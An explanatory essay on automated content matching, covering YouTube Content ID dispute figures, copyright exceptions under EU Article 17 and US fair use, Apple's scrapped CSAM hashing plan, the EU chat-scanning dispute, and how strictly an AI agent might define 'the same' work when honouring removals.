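A parody has to remind its audience of the original, so a good one may well be similar enough to match. When a comedian sings new words over a band's recording, the backing track is identical to the original, and the matcher can't detect that the words make fun of the band. If the comedian hired musicians to play the same tune, the joke would be the same, but an ordinary audio fingerprint would probably not match the new recording to the band's.

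Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that claims about AI imitations of people now appear in the same menu as Content ID matches. A blocked video doesn't bring a copyright strike, but the uploader cannot choose to share its revenue instead of having it blocked.

A newspaper might keep a phone video with music in it because the video is evidence of what a guard did, and cutting out the music might make people doubt the footage. The EU's rules on terrorist content make an allowance for journalism, education and research, so one hash could match both a prohibited propaganda video and a permitted documentary about it.

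A copyright exception applies only to copyright claims. If the critic reviewed a photography exhibition and reproduced the woman's festival portrait, the photographer might have no claim, but the woman could still object on privacy grounds.

### What the dispute figures measure

Content ID provides the largest body of evidence on how people respond to matches. It made about 2.5 billion claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Most were automated. Uploaders disputed about 12.8 million, or 0.51% of all claims, and won 67% of those disputes, down from 70% the year before.

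In late 2023, uploaders disputed 0.42% of YouTube's automatic claims and 0.97% of the claims that rightsholders made by hand. YouTube presents the low dispute rate as a sign of accuracy and attributes the difference to years of tuning its software. But rightsholders make manual claims on videos that the software missed, sometimes because the work appears only briefly. A brief appearance is more likely to be a lawful quotation, so manual claims might attract more disputes however well the software worked.

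EFF replies that uploaders are afraid to dispute claims. If a dispute and an appeal both fail, the claimant can file a legal removal request. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, a valid request takes the video down and gives the channel a copyright strike, and a creator can lose the channel after three strikes within 90 days. EFF describes a music reviewer who accepts every claim, and loses most or all of the direct income from those videos, rather than spend months fighting.

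EFF's evidence comes largely from people who make a living on YouTube. It shows that fear prevents some disputes, but not how many. Other uploaders may not care. Rightsholders usually leave claimed videos online and collect the advertising revenue, so someone who posts a family video with a song in the background loses little by accepting the claim. A creator who depends on that revenue can lose a lot, even though the video stays up. Grosse Ruse-Khan argues in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* that this monetization deserves more attention, because most of the debate has been about blocking.

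Some people also complain without filing a dispute. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) studies creators who contest claims in public videos.

In late 2023, uploaders did not appeal 94% of the disputes they lost. Of the appeals they did file, including some that skipped the dispute stage, 54% succeeded, and in 2025, 75% did. These success rates could mean that many people with good cases give up too soon, or that only people with good cases continue.

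Uploaders object more often when a claim has taken their video down. In 2025 they contested 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form. Some of the difference probably reflects weaker claims, since YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the form's requests to be likely false assertions of ownership. But uploaders also have more to gain from objecting when their video has been removed.

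The dispute rate is a poor measure of how accurate the claims are. If every successful dispute in 2025 corrected a wrong claim, there were at least about 8.7 million wrong claims, or 0.35% of the total, but this count leaves out the wrong claims that nobody successfully disputed.

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders successfully dispute | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
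| All of them | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| 1 in 10 | 87 million | 3.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 866 million | 35% |

The dispute figures are compatible with every row.

#### Why a released claim may have been correct

The calculation also assumes that every successful dispute exposed an error, which is doubtful. YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant releases the claim or fails to respond within 30 days. A record label might let a valid claim lapse because the video earns almost nothing, the two sides have since agreed on a license, or nobody at the label read the message. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* questions whether a 30-day wait is really a result in the uploader's favor.

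Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube’s Transparency Report (July 2023 – December 2023)* overstates abuse. It describes about 2.7 million claims as abusive, apparently because uploaders had disputed them successfully. YouTube reserves the word "abuse" for deliberate attempts to remove content through false claims of ownership, and a successful dispute doesn't show that the claim was deliberately false.

A claim that survives an appeal may still be wrong. In October 2026, Media Nov Records claimed to own the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that YouTube took her video down, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media. Its reason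 had nothing to do with who owned the recording. It said the video had earned no revenue and received no views, although it had 125,000. This was apparently a takedown request rather than an ordinary Content ID claim, but it shows that the outcome of a dispute may not reveal whether the claim was valid.

#### A test that does not rely on disputes

Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune*, measured errors more directly by uploading several thousand videos privately and recording which ones Content ID flagged. They report that it flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone (over-enforcement) and missed 45% of those it should have flagged (under-enforcement). They describe the technology as advanced and trace the imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules about who can use it. They also blame much of the over-enforcement on "copyright trolls", who claim works they have no right to.

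This is better evidence than the dispute rate because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to complain. But it doesn't mean that 45% of all Content ID claims are wrong. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 5% of uploaded music is free of valid claims and that the test's error rates apply to the whole site. The share of claims that are wrong would then be

(0.05 × 0.45) / (0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.55) ≈ 4%.

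That is about 12 times the share that uploaders successfully disputed in 2025.

Bechtold and colleagues also found that Content ID doesn't account for differences in copyright law between countries. TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* describes a case from years earlier. A German music professor posted a video that included a performance first published in 1962 and received a claim in less than three minutes, although the performance was in the public domain under German law. YouTube restored the video quickly after he objected. He then opened a test account for more copyright-free recordings and received more claims. An agent that relied on a match alone could make the same mistake, because a recording's fingerprint is the same in every country.

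### What the law requires of filters and notices

European copyright law both encourages and limits automatic matching. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive can make a video-sharing platform liable for infringing uploads unless the platform meets several duties, including efforts to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. The IPKat's legal analysis *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union saw no valid alternative to automatic filters for meeting some of these duties.

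The same article protects lawful uploads. Under it, cooperation between platforms and rightsholders "shall not result in the prevention of the availability" of works that don't infringe. Users in every member state must be able to rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche, which the critic and the comedian could both invoke.

Poland asked the Court to annul the directive's filtering duties, arguing that they threatened freedom of expression. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), case C-401/19, the Court refused. It accepted that the filters interfere with free expression but, as EFF explains, considered the directive's safeguards adequate, including the rule that lawful uploads must stay available. The Court's press release, reproduced in CR International's *Court of Justice of the EU* (2022), adds that a filter would be incompatible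 with free expression if it "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" and so could block lawful communications.

A fingerprint can't distinguish a parody from a pirated copy, so it is hard for platforms to satisfy both duties. They might come closest by automatically blocking only matches that leave little room for an exception, such as an entire film, and leaving short excerpts online until a person has reviewed them. Article 17 also requires a complaints process with human review. That may not be enough, because the Court was concerned about blocking at the moment of upload, and a week's delay could make a video about a current event worthless.

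In the United States, the main exception is *fair use*. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the person used, and the effect on its market. A fingerprint system can estimate how much of a recording appears in a video, which is relevant to the third factor, but it can't assess the purpose or the market effect.

In *Lenz v. Universal*, the music company Universal had asked YouTube to remove a mother's home video of her small child dancing to a Prince song. The federal appeals court held that a rightsholder must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. But as EFF's white paper explains, the court also held that a rightsholder who sincerely believes a use is unlawful has met this duty, even if the belief is wrong. EFF objects that this gives rightsholders no incentive to learn what fair use involves.

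The duty applies to legal takedown notices. Content ID is YouTube's private system, and a claimant can use it to take a video's advertising revenue without sending a notice. Even when YouTube receives notices, it rarely rejects them because of copyright exceptions. In late 2023, it cited exceptions when turning down 0.42% of the requests made through its public web form. In one of these requests, a company asked YouTube to remove a video criticizing its business practices, on the grounds that the video included excerpts from its commercial.

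For an agent, a takedown notice is evidence that somebody objected to one use. If the notice targeted a fan's upload on site A, the sender at most considered whether that upload was fair use. Nobody has considered whether a critic's review that includes the same material is fair use, because the notice didn't cover it.

Neither Article 17 nor *Lenz* directly requires an agent to make exceptions, because Article 17 governs content-sharing platforms and *Lenz* governs people who send notices. An agent that leaves a lawful parody out of a private slide show breaks neither rule, but it gives its user a poorer result.

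### Where context almost never helps

CSAM is different because the material itself is illegal. Nobody can license it, and a critic, comedian or newspaper has no right to reproduce it. Narrow exceptions let police, courts and bodies such as the IWF handle it for their work, but a journalist who saves a copy as evidence may be committing a crime.

An agent therefore needs little information beyond a correct match with an entry that trained assessors have verified. If the agent doubts the match, it should not open the item to look for a credit line or license, and it can't show the picture to its user, as it might with a festival portrait.

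An intimate image of an adult may be lawful if the person in it agreed to its publication, but a page that hosts it gives little reliable evidence of consent. A caption such as "posted with permission" could come from the person pictured or from a harasser.

### What an agent can see around a match

Unlike a matcher, an agent can read the page around a song or picture. It can see that the critic discusses the chorus after playing it, that the highlights video appears on the festival's own account, or that the newspaper published the phone video with a report about the guard. It may find a license notice and follow the link to check the terms. It can also ask its user what the material is for and whether they have permission.

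All these clues can mislead. The festival's account might be fake, since YouTube reports that impersonators use its copyright tools. A license notice may have expired, or may come from someone who never owned the recording. A missing notice proves little, because most licenses are private. An agent could also easily mistake a credit line for a license, but crediting the copyright owner isn't the same as having permission, and YouTube rejects uploaders' objections that rest only on having given credit.

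Parody and criticism require more judgment. An agent may take a joke literally, or treat a straightforward copy as a parody because the word "parody" is in its title. If it knows only one country's law, it may apply the wrong exception. To assess fair use, it might have to estimate whether a video replaces sales of the original, and the page is unlikely to contain that information.

The agent must also consider how its own use differs from the one it found. The festival's license covers the highlights video and probably doesn't let the agent's user put the same song in a slide show. If the agent copies twelve seconds of music from the review, the copy omits the criticism that justified the quotation. The newspaper may have good reason to preserve its phone video, but that reason doesn't extend to someone who wants the song as background music. In each case, summarizing the page or linking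 to it would be much less of a problem than reposting the recording.

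## What checking for matches reveals about people

To check a picture against a list, someone has to compute its fingerprint and someone has to compare it with the entries. Who does each job determines who learns that the picture exists, whether it matched and who has it. This may hardly matter for a public festival photograph. But a user who lets an agent gather festival pictures may also give it access to a photo library and an email account, where a careless check could let a company learn about pictures only the family has seen.

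### Three ways to divide the work

Most platforms check uploads on their own servers. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) reproduces the EU's temporary rules on scanning messages, which describe this arrangement. The service already holds the picture, so from a match it learns only that a particular account sent a particular listed picture. Users can't inspect the list or the matcher, so they have to trust the service to look only for what it says it looks for.

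Apple's 2021 plan moved the comparison to the customer's phone and used encryption to hide both the list and the result.

StopNCII protects the person who reports a picture, since it and the participating companies receive only the hash, according to *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*. But to find copies, a company has to hash what its other users upload, generally on its own servers, which is much less private than the reporting process.

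| Who computes the hash | What leaves the device | What the company learns about unlisted pictures | What the company learns about listed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service, on its server | The picture | Potentially everything, because it holds them | Which account sent them |
| The phone, in Apple's plan | The picture and an encrypted result | Nothing from the check | Nothing until an account has about 30, then a small version of each |
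| The person reporting, with StopNCII | Only the hash | Nothing, because she sends no hash of them | The hash, and the picture itself if somebody uploads a copy |

### How Apple planned to limit what it learned

Apple's check applied only to pictures on their way to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. If a customer had switched that service off, the phone would not hash any pictures. Otherwise, as Apple explained, the process had five steps:

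1. Apple would build the list from hashes that at least two child-safety organizations, under different governments, had supplied independently. It would encrypt the list and ship it inside the operating system.
2. Before uploading a picture, the phone would compute its NeuralHash and compare it with the encrypted list. A technique called *private set intersection* would keep the phone from learning the result.
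3. The phone would upload the picture with a *safety voucher*, an encrypted package containing the result, the hash and a small version of the picture.
4. Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching pictures only after the account had passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. They could never open the others.
5. Apple's reviewers would look at the small versions. If they saw CSAM, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

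The fourth step relied on *threshold secret sharing*, which splits a key into shares that reveal nothing about it until someone has a minimum number of them, called the threshold. Apple's example splits a secret into a thousand shares, any ten of which are enough to recover it.

A standard way to do this hides the secret in a curve. For a threshold of two, the curve is a straight line, the secret is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis, and each share is one point on it. Someone who knows only that the line passes through height 7 at position 1 can't tell where it crosses the axis. A second point, at height 9 and position 2, shows that the line rises by 2 at each step, so the secret is 5. For a threshold of t, the curve is

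f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹,

where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Any t points determine the curve, but t − 1 points leave every value of s possible. In Apple's plan, only matching pictures would give the servers usable shares.

An account with 12 matches would look suspicious even if Apple couldn't open any of them. To hide the true count, the phone would sometimes replace a real voucher with a dummy, and below the threshold Apple couldn't tell dummies from matches.

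The threshold also protected people with no listed pictures. At Apple's worst-case rate of one false match in a million pictures, the chance that a library of 100,000 innocent pictures contains at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If a single match had been enough to trigger review, Apple's reviewers might have seen a private picture from nearly one in ten such accounts. With a threshold of 30 matches, they would almost never have seen one, provided the errors were independent.

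### Why people objected anyway

Apple called its plan significantly more private than scanning in the cloud, which was true compared with a server that can read every picture. Many critics, however, were comparing the plan with a phone that doesn't check its owner's pictures at all.

Security researchers and EFF worried that governments could use the system for mass surveillance, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) also found the privacy implications very concerning, but noted that Apple had announced three separate changes at once. One of the others warned children about sexually explicit pictures in the Messages app. It used a classifier rather than comparing pictures with a list, and it sent no reports to Apple, so objections to the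 photo matching don't automatically apply to it.

Governments are a concern because a matcher finds whatever is on its list, and Apple could not lawfully hold the original pictures to check what was there. Apple assumed in its own analysis that other material might get onto the list by mistake or through coercion. The requirement for two organizations was one defense. Apple also promised to publish a code identifying each version of the list, so that customers could confirm they had the same list as everyone else and auditors could verify where it came from. If a political cartoon got onto the list anyway, the reviewers would see that the matched image was not CSAM and would not report its owner.

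These are good defenses against one government secretly adding pictures, but they would do less against a law that openly required Apple to search for something else. Two governments could agree on a list of banned political material, and a court could order the reviewers to report it. Apple said it would refuse such requests, but a company that sells phones in a country can find it hard to disobey that country's laws.

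A government could also order a platform to add hashes to a server-side list, where customers have even less chance of noticing. But a matcher on a server can check only what people send to it, while one on a phone could also reach messages, notes and pictures that the owner never uploads. Apple's software limited the check to iCloud Photos, but a later update could have removed that limit. The anoni.net community (2026) recounts in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* that a group of cryptographers and security researchers argued in 2021 that scanning on devices amounts in practice to bulk interception spread across every device.

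Apple postponed the launch in September 2021, according to *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*, and later scrapped the plan. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, links to a post on the same blog, dated 7 December 2022, about Apple abandoning it.

### What the hash itself gives away

*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* tested four prominent perceptual hash functions and found that people with ordinary consumer hardware could recover some of the original image from its hash. The EU's rules describe a hash as "non-reconvertible", meaning that nobody can turn it back into the picture, which is too strong a claim for perceptual hashes. The paper recommends that removal tools compare hashes through cryptographic protocols that keep the hashes hidden.

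A former partner might recognize someone in a partial reconstruction of the photograph, though a stranger might not. The risk also depends on who can get hold of the hash. Each company that joins StopNCII can block more copies, but it is also another place the hash could leak from.

A hash still reveals less than the picture itself. A woman whose picture is already spreading may reasonably accept a small risk of partial reconstruction to have copies blocked. The choice is harder for someone who only fears that a picture will get out, because her hash could be the first information about it to leave her device.

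A leaked list can also expose people even if nobody reconstructs an image from its hash. Someone who already has a woman's picture could find its hash on the list and learn that she has reported it.

### What an agent's lookup discloses

An agent that sends each picture to a remote service for checking shows that service every picture its user views. Sending hashes instead adds little privacy when the pictures are public. The service's operator could hash the festival's online gallery in advance and recognize those pictures whenever an agent checked them, without reconstructing any picture from its hash.

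A slide show of fifty pictures might produce fifty lookups, each with a time and a network address. If the user then reads about an abortion clinic or a street protest, the pictures could identify the pages. A service set up to honor removals could thus record what people read. The operator could promise to delete its logs, but users would have to trust it to do so.

An agent with its own copy of the list would not have to ask anyone else whether an image matches. Storage is hardly an obstacle, because a list as long as the IWF's at the end of 2025 would take up only about 103 megabytes as PDQ hashes. But anyone who reverse-engineered the agent could extract the list.

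A local copy also goes out of date. The IWF added about 870 hashes a day in 2025, so a month-old copy would lack roughly 26,000 entries. If a woman withdrew her hash from a list, thousands of laptops might keep it until their next update, and a laptop that never went online again would keep it indefinitely.

Apple's design looks like a compromise, since the list was on the device but unreadable. An agent couldn't use it unchanged, because Apple deliberately kept the result from the phone. An agent has to know the result to leave a picture out, and it has to know after one match, not thirty. Other forms of private set intersection give the result to the person asking and hide the query from the list's operator. They would prevent the operator from keeping a record of what the user reads, but a user could still probe the list by submitting many pictures. They are also simplest when a match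 means identical hashes, while PDQ matches hashes by the distance between them.

#### Private files are different from public pages

When an agent checks a picture from a public page, the lookup discloses that its user was interested in something anyone could see, but a lookup from a photo library can disclose that the picture exists. The library also shows other people, such as children, friends and former partners, who never agreed to let an agent examine their pictures.

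The agent's answer can also reveal that someone reported a picture. A man might ask his agent to sort old photographs and be told that one of them matches a StopNCII entry. If the woman in the photograph reported it because she was afraid of him, the agent has just told him that she did. Leaving the picture out without explanation reveals less, but he may still guess why it is missing. Saying only that it "can't include some items" would reveal even less, but the agent would then be vague with users who have done nothing wrong.

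An agent could reduce these risks by checking fewer pictures. Sorting an album publishes nothing, so the agent could wait until its user asks it to post or send a picture, and check only that one. The user would then disclose one lookup instead of thousands. The agent would miss listed pictures that stay in the album, but a removal from a website doesn't normally require anyone to search private albums for copies.

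### The European dispute over scanning messages

EU lawmakers have debated for years whether companies may scan private communications for known material. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, so an email or messaging provider needs an exception before it can compare attachments with a hash list. A temporary regulation introduced one in 2021.

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228, with 92 abstentions, against extending the exception, according to the Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exception lapsed after 3 April.

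It returned through an unusual procedure. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, explains that national governments sent the proposal back for a second reading, where Parliament needed 360 votes, a majority of all members, to reject it. On 9 July, only 314 members voted to reject it, with 276 against rejection, so it survived. The new exception applies from 31 July 2026 until 3 April 2028.

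Parliament managed to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The exclusion covers communications to which such encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Without the words "will be", a phone could check a picture just before encrypting it, much as Apple had planned to check pictures before uploading them. EDRi also reads the amendments as protection against scanning on the device. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) gives WhatsApp and Signal as examples of exempt apps. Microsoft can scan Outlook, Google can scan Gmail and Meta can scan Instagram, according to Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle* (2026).

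The rules limit what providers can keep from messages they may scan. A provider must delete data immediately if it finds no suspected abuse, and otherwise within 12 months at most. It must also tell users about the scanning, give them a way to complain and publish its error rates. A person has to confirm previously unidentified material before the provider reports it, but the rules don't require this for known material. Without human review, a false match can send a private family photograph to an outside organization, but review means that an employee sees the photograph.

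#### The case for scanning

Child-protection bodies argue that matching helps the police identify and rescue victims, and stops pictures of past abuse from circulating. The regulation refers to the further harm to victims whose pictures people may have been sharing for years. According to anoni.net, the IWF wrote in November 2025 that technology for matching known images was effective, already in use and protective of privacy. The IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* also argues for preventing uploads in encrypted services as a way to stop the material from spreading while protecting privacy.

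A coalition of child rights advocates wants a permanent legal basis that would also cover grooming, in which adults approach children online to abuse them. The European Commission's representative said in November that some providers weren't searching at scale across the EU because they were unsure of the law. If so, a series of temporary exceptions protects children less than a permanent rule would.

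#### The case against

Privacy groups object that the scanning covers everyone, including people nobody suspects. The German Bar Association argues that making mass surveillance voluntary for companies doesn't make it lawful. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), the association would allow searches only for known abuse material, and only against identified suspects on a judge's order. It also wants protection for messages between lawyers and their clients.

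Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, reports in *‘Danger to Democracy’* that more than 500 scientists signed a letter opposing it in September 2025. The letter said that detection on devices inherently undermines end-to-end encryption and warned of unacceptable error rates. Nearly 600 signed another letter before the December negotiations, according to Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026).

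The warning about errors is most convincing for software that judges new pictures or conversations. Matching known pictures makes fewer mistakes and draws less political opposition. In July, 345 members of Parliament voted to forbid scanning for unknown material, 15 fewer than they needed.

The two sides would still disagree if matching were perfect. On Microsoft's services in 2024, about one checked item in 370,000 was CSAM. Supporters can say that a computer compared the rest with a list and no person needed to see them. Opponents answer that the company opened hundreds of thousands of private items to find one. The EU's regulation supports opponents on one point, that voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users whether or not anything matches, but it allows this interference for a limited purpose. People still dispute whether checking everyone is proportionate, and a representative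 of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft says the Commission's own evaluation gives no clear answer.

#### Where the negotiations stood in December

The Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, began negotiating permanent rules on 9 December 2025, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. The sixth round of talks, on 29 September 2026, ended without agreement on scanning private chats, as Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

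The Parliament wants searches to target particular users and have a judge's approval. The Council and Commission disagree. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that governments were apparently considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiators. According to a German diplomatic cable from November, at least nine countries wanted providers to be free to search for known material, new material and grooming.

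The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but a document leaked on 1 December contained a proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the Council, to drop their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit scanning on devices. The institutions had still not settled the main disputes when national ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators were due to meet again on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the temporary exception stays in force until April 2028.

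The exception is written for companies that provide messaging and email. An agent that a user runs to sort an inbox is probably not such a provider, and the user is entitled to read the messages anyway. The exception could matter if an email company supplied the agent and used it to check attachments for the company's own purposes. The company would then be scanning its customers' mail, and calling the scanner an agent probably wouldn't change that.

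## Which standard of sameness an agent should use

An agent that finds a possible copy of a restricted work usually has no rule for how alike the two must be. Where a law supplies one, it rarely binds the agent. A developer who wants to honor removals anyway has to choose a standard, and there are at least five candidates:

- *Same file*: the two files contain exactly the same bytes.
- *Same appearance*: the two items look or sound alike enough for their fingerprints to fall within a threshold.
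- *Recognizable part*: the new item contains a piece of the restricted work that someone who knew the work would recognize.
- *Same work*: the new item is a version of the same creation, such as another performance of a song or a revised edition of an essay.
- *Same substance*: the new item shows or tells people the same thing, even if its maker copied nothing. An AI-made picture of the scene would count, and so would a description in words.

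These standards get broader down the list, but a broader one doesn't always include everything a narrower one does. A critic's review that plays twelve seconds of the band's recording contains a recognizable part of it but isn't a version of the song, while the fan's cover is a version of the song that uses none of the recording. A developer therefore can't choose a standard only by deciding how broad it should be.

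### What librarians count as the same

Librarians faced this problem long before the web, because a reader who asks for the *Odyssey* may want any translation or one in particular. IFLA's *Functional Requirements for Bibliographic Records* (1997), from the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions, set out four levels of sameness. The current Library Reference Model from IFLA keeps all four:

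- A *work* is "the intellectual or artistic content of a distinct creation", such as Homer's *Odyssey*.
- An *expression* is one particular set of words, sounds or images that conveys the work, such as Robert Fagles's English translation.
- A *manifestation* is the set of all copies that share the same content and physical form, such as the 1997 Penguin edition of Fagles.
- An *item* is a single copy, such as the second one on the shelf at the Library of Congress.

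In everyday speech, people use the same word for different levels. A Library of Congress brochure (2004) gives the example of "book," which means a work in "who wrote that book" and an expression in "who translated that book." "Picture" and "song" are just as ambiguous, so a request to "take down my picture" could refer to any of the four levels.

In IFLA's terms, the renamed file on site B is another item of the original's manifestation. The recompressed copy on site C is probably a new manifestation of the same expression, because compression changes the picture's form but hardly changes what it conveys. The crop on site D is a new expression of the same work because it leaves out some of the content. IFLA treats added notes as separate works, so the screenshot on site E combines two works, the photograph and its very short caption.

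The next frame, on site F, is harder to classify. IFLA treats two oil paintings of the same view as distinct works, even if one artist painted both, as long as each took independent effort. Two frames taken in burst mode with one press of a button involve little independent effort, but there is some if the photographer waited a second for a better smile.

IFLA leaves such boundaries to cataloguing conventions and users' needs. Two expressions belong to one work if most users would regard them as intellectually equivalent for most purposes. But these users are people trying to find and obtain things, and the model excludes most information about rights. A reader looking for festival pictures might consider the portrait and the captioned screenshot equivalent, but the woman might not if the caption insults her. The four levels help a developer say what a removal covers, but they don't determine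 whose view of equivalence should count.

### Types and tokens

Philosophers use a simpler distinction, between types and tokens. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces it to a 1906 passage by C. S. Peirce. Peirce observed that a page of English contains about twenty *the*s, although the language has only one word "the". Each printed *the* is a token, and the word itself is the type. Likewise, "Hey Jude" is usually considered a type, and each performance of it a token.

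Peirce introduced the distinction by counting, and counting also separates the five standards. Suppose someone asks how many different pictures there are on sites A to F, including the original that site A deleted:

| Standard | Closest level in IFLA's model | Number of different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Same file | Manifestation | Five, because only B is identical to the original |
| Same appearance | Expression | Four, if D, E and F all fall outside the threshold |
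| Recognizable part | None, since it can be any piece of an expression | Two, because only F is separate |
| Same work | Work | One or two, depending on F |
| Same substance | None, since it is broader than a work | One |

The second row of the table is oversimplified. All tokens of a type belong to one group, but similarity doesn't sort things into groups this way, as the example of the CD, its remaster and the poor copy shows. "Same appearance" can therefore only mean the same as one particular listed picture.

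In two of Liebesman's examples, what makes something a token of a type lies outside the token itself, not in how it looks or sounds. A badly botched performance may still count as "Hey Jude" because of the performer's connection to the song. The same written letters, "car", may be an English noun or a French conjunction meaning "because".

Copyright depends a good deal on where a picture came from, but a fingerprint doesn't contain that information and an agent rarely has it. Two festivalgoers standing side by side could take almost identical photographs of the stage, and the removal of one person's photograph is no reason to suppress the other's. A heavily disguised copy still comes from the original, even if no matcher can connect them.

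### Four cases

The standards lead to different results in the running example of the photograph and in three other cases. In the first, the band withdraws a song and a fan's cover stays online. In the second, a writer takes down an essay that wrongly accuses the festival's treasurer of theft, corrects the paragraph and republishes the essay. In the third, a news site removes an article, but a blog still has a short summary of it.

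| Standard | Versions of the photograph covered | Cover of the song | Corrected essay | Summary of the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same file | B | No | No | No |
| Same appearance | B and C; D, E and F depend on the method and threshold | Normally no | Probably yes | No |
| Recognizable part | B, C, D and E | Yes if the band withdrew the song, no if only the recording | Yes | Only if it quotes the article |
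| Same work | B, C, D, E and perhaps F | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same substance | All five | Yes | Yes, apart from the accusation | Yes |

Whether "yes" is the right answer depends on why the band removed the song. If the band withdrew it because a verse humiliates a real person, the fan's cover repeats that verse, so a "same work" rule gives the result the band wanted. If the band took down only its studio recording in a quarrel with its label, the reason for the removal doesn't apply to the cover. A literal "same work" rule would also include the sheet music, because IFLA considers notation another expression of the song. The rule normally wouldn't apply to a comedian's version with new words, because IFLA treats parodies as new works.

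#### The corrected essay

An agent could suppress the version of the essay that the author wants people to read, because a text fingerprint would probably match both versions, as with the anonymized Belgian article. The "same file" standard avoids this but misses every reformatted copy that still contains the accusation.

The agent needs to distinguish two expressions of one work. IFLA calls a revised text a new expression but allows minor spelling corrections to count as variations within the old one. Applying that rule requires judging how important a change is, which a distance between texts doesn't measure. For example, adding the word "not" to an accusation reverses its meaning but changes fewer characters than fixing a dozen typos.

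An agent can also get this case wrong by using an old version it stored itself, rather than a copy it found on another site. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested how commercial AI search services handle web pages. They put unguessable codes in pages on their own servers, asked the services about them, changed the text and asked again. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could give outdated ones for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the new page, about 60% of its follow-up answers were still outdated. The answers didn't show how old the stored copy was.

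The accusation against the treasurer could therefore remain in an agent's answers for a day after the author corrected it. But services change quickly, and partway through the study Anthropic's service began to respect one of the caching instructions that publishers use, on the researchers' own pages.

#### The summary

IFLA counts summaries as new works, so only "same substance" covers the blog's summary. If a court found the article defamatory, a summary that repeats the accusation spreads the same falsehood. If the news site's license for the article expired, a short summary in the blogger's own words probably does no harm. The law gives developers little guidance. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), most jurisdictions have not settled the copyright status of text that an agent synthesizes from several sources, and it is unclear whether an agent that presents such text acts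 as a platform or a publisher.

For a retracted scientific article, however, a summary that begins by saying that the journal retracted it serves the purpose of the retraction better than silence does. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) notes that retracted research can mislead scholars who consult an archived copy from before the retraction, or a Wikipedia page that relies on it. An agent that silently skipped the article would leave those readers no better informed.

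#### AI-made pictures

The "same substance" standard is most tempting for AI-made pictures. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an explicit AI-made image on Instagram that was apparently based on a photograph of a woman in beachwear. Meta removed the image and added it to a match list. The listed fingerprint can match copies of that image, but a new image generated from the same photograph would probably need its own entry, while a "same substance" rule would cover both.

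The "recognizable part" standard would be risky in this case. If the listed AI-made image kept the woman's face and pose, an agent might match it to the beachwear photograph and suppress an ordinary picture that she may have been happy to publish.

### The case for a strict standard

Someone who favors strictness could argue as follows:

1. An agent that finds a match usually doesn't know why the removal happened or how far it was meant to reach.
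2. Every step away from an exact copy brings in more material that nobody decided to remove.
3. Users rarely notice what an agent has left out, so they can't correct its mistakes.
4. The agent should therefore act only on identical files, or on copies that a person couldn't tell from the original.

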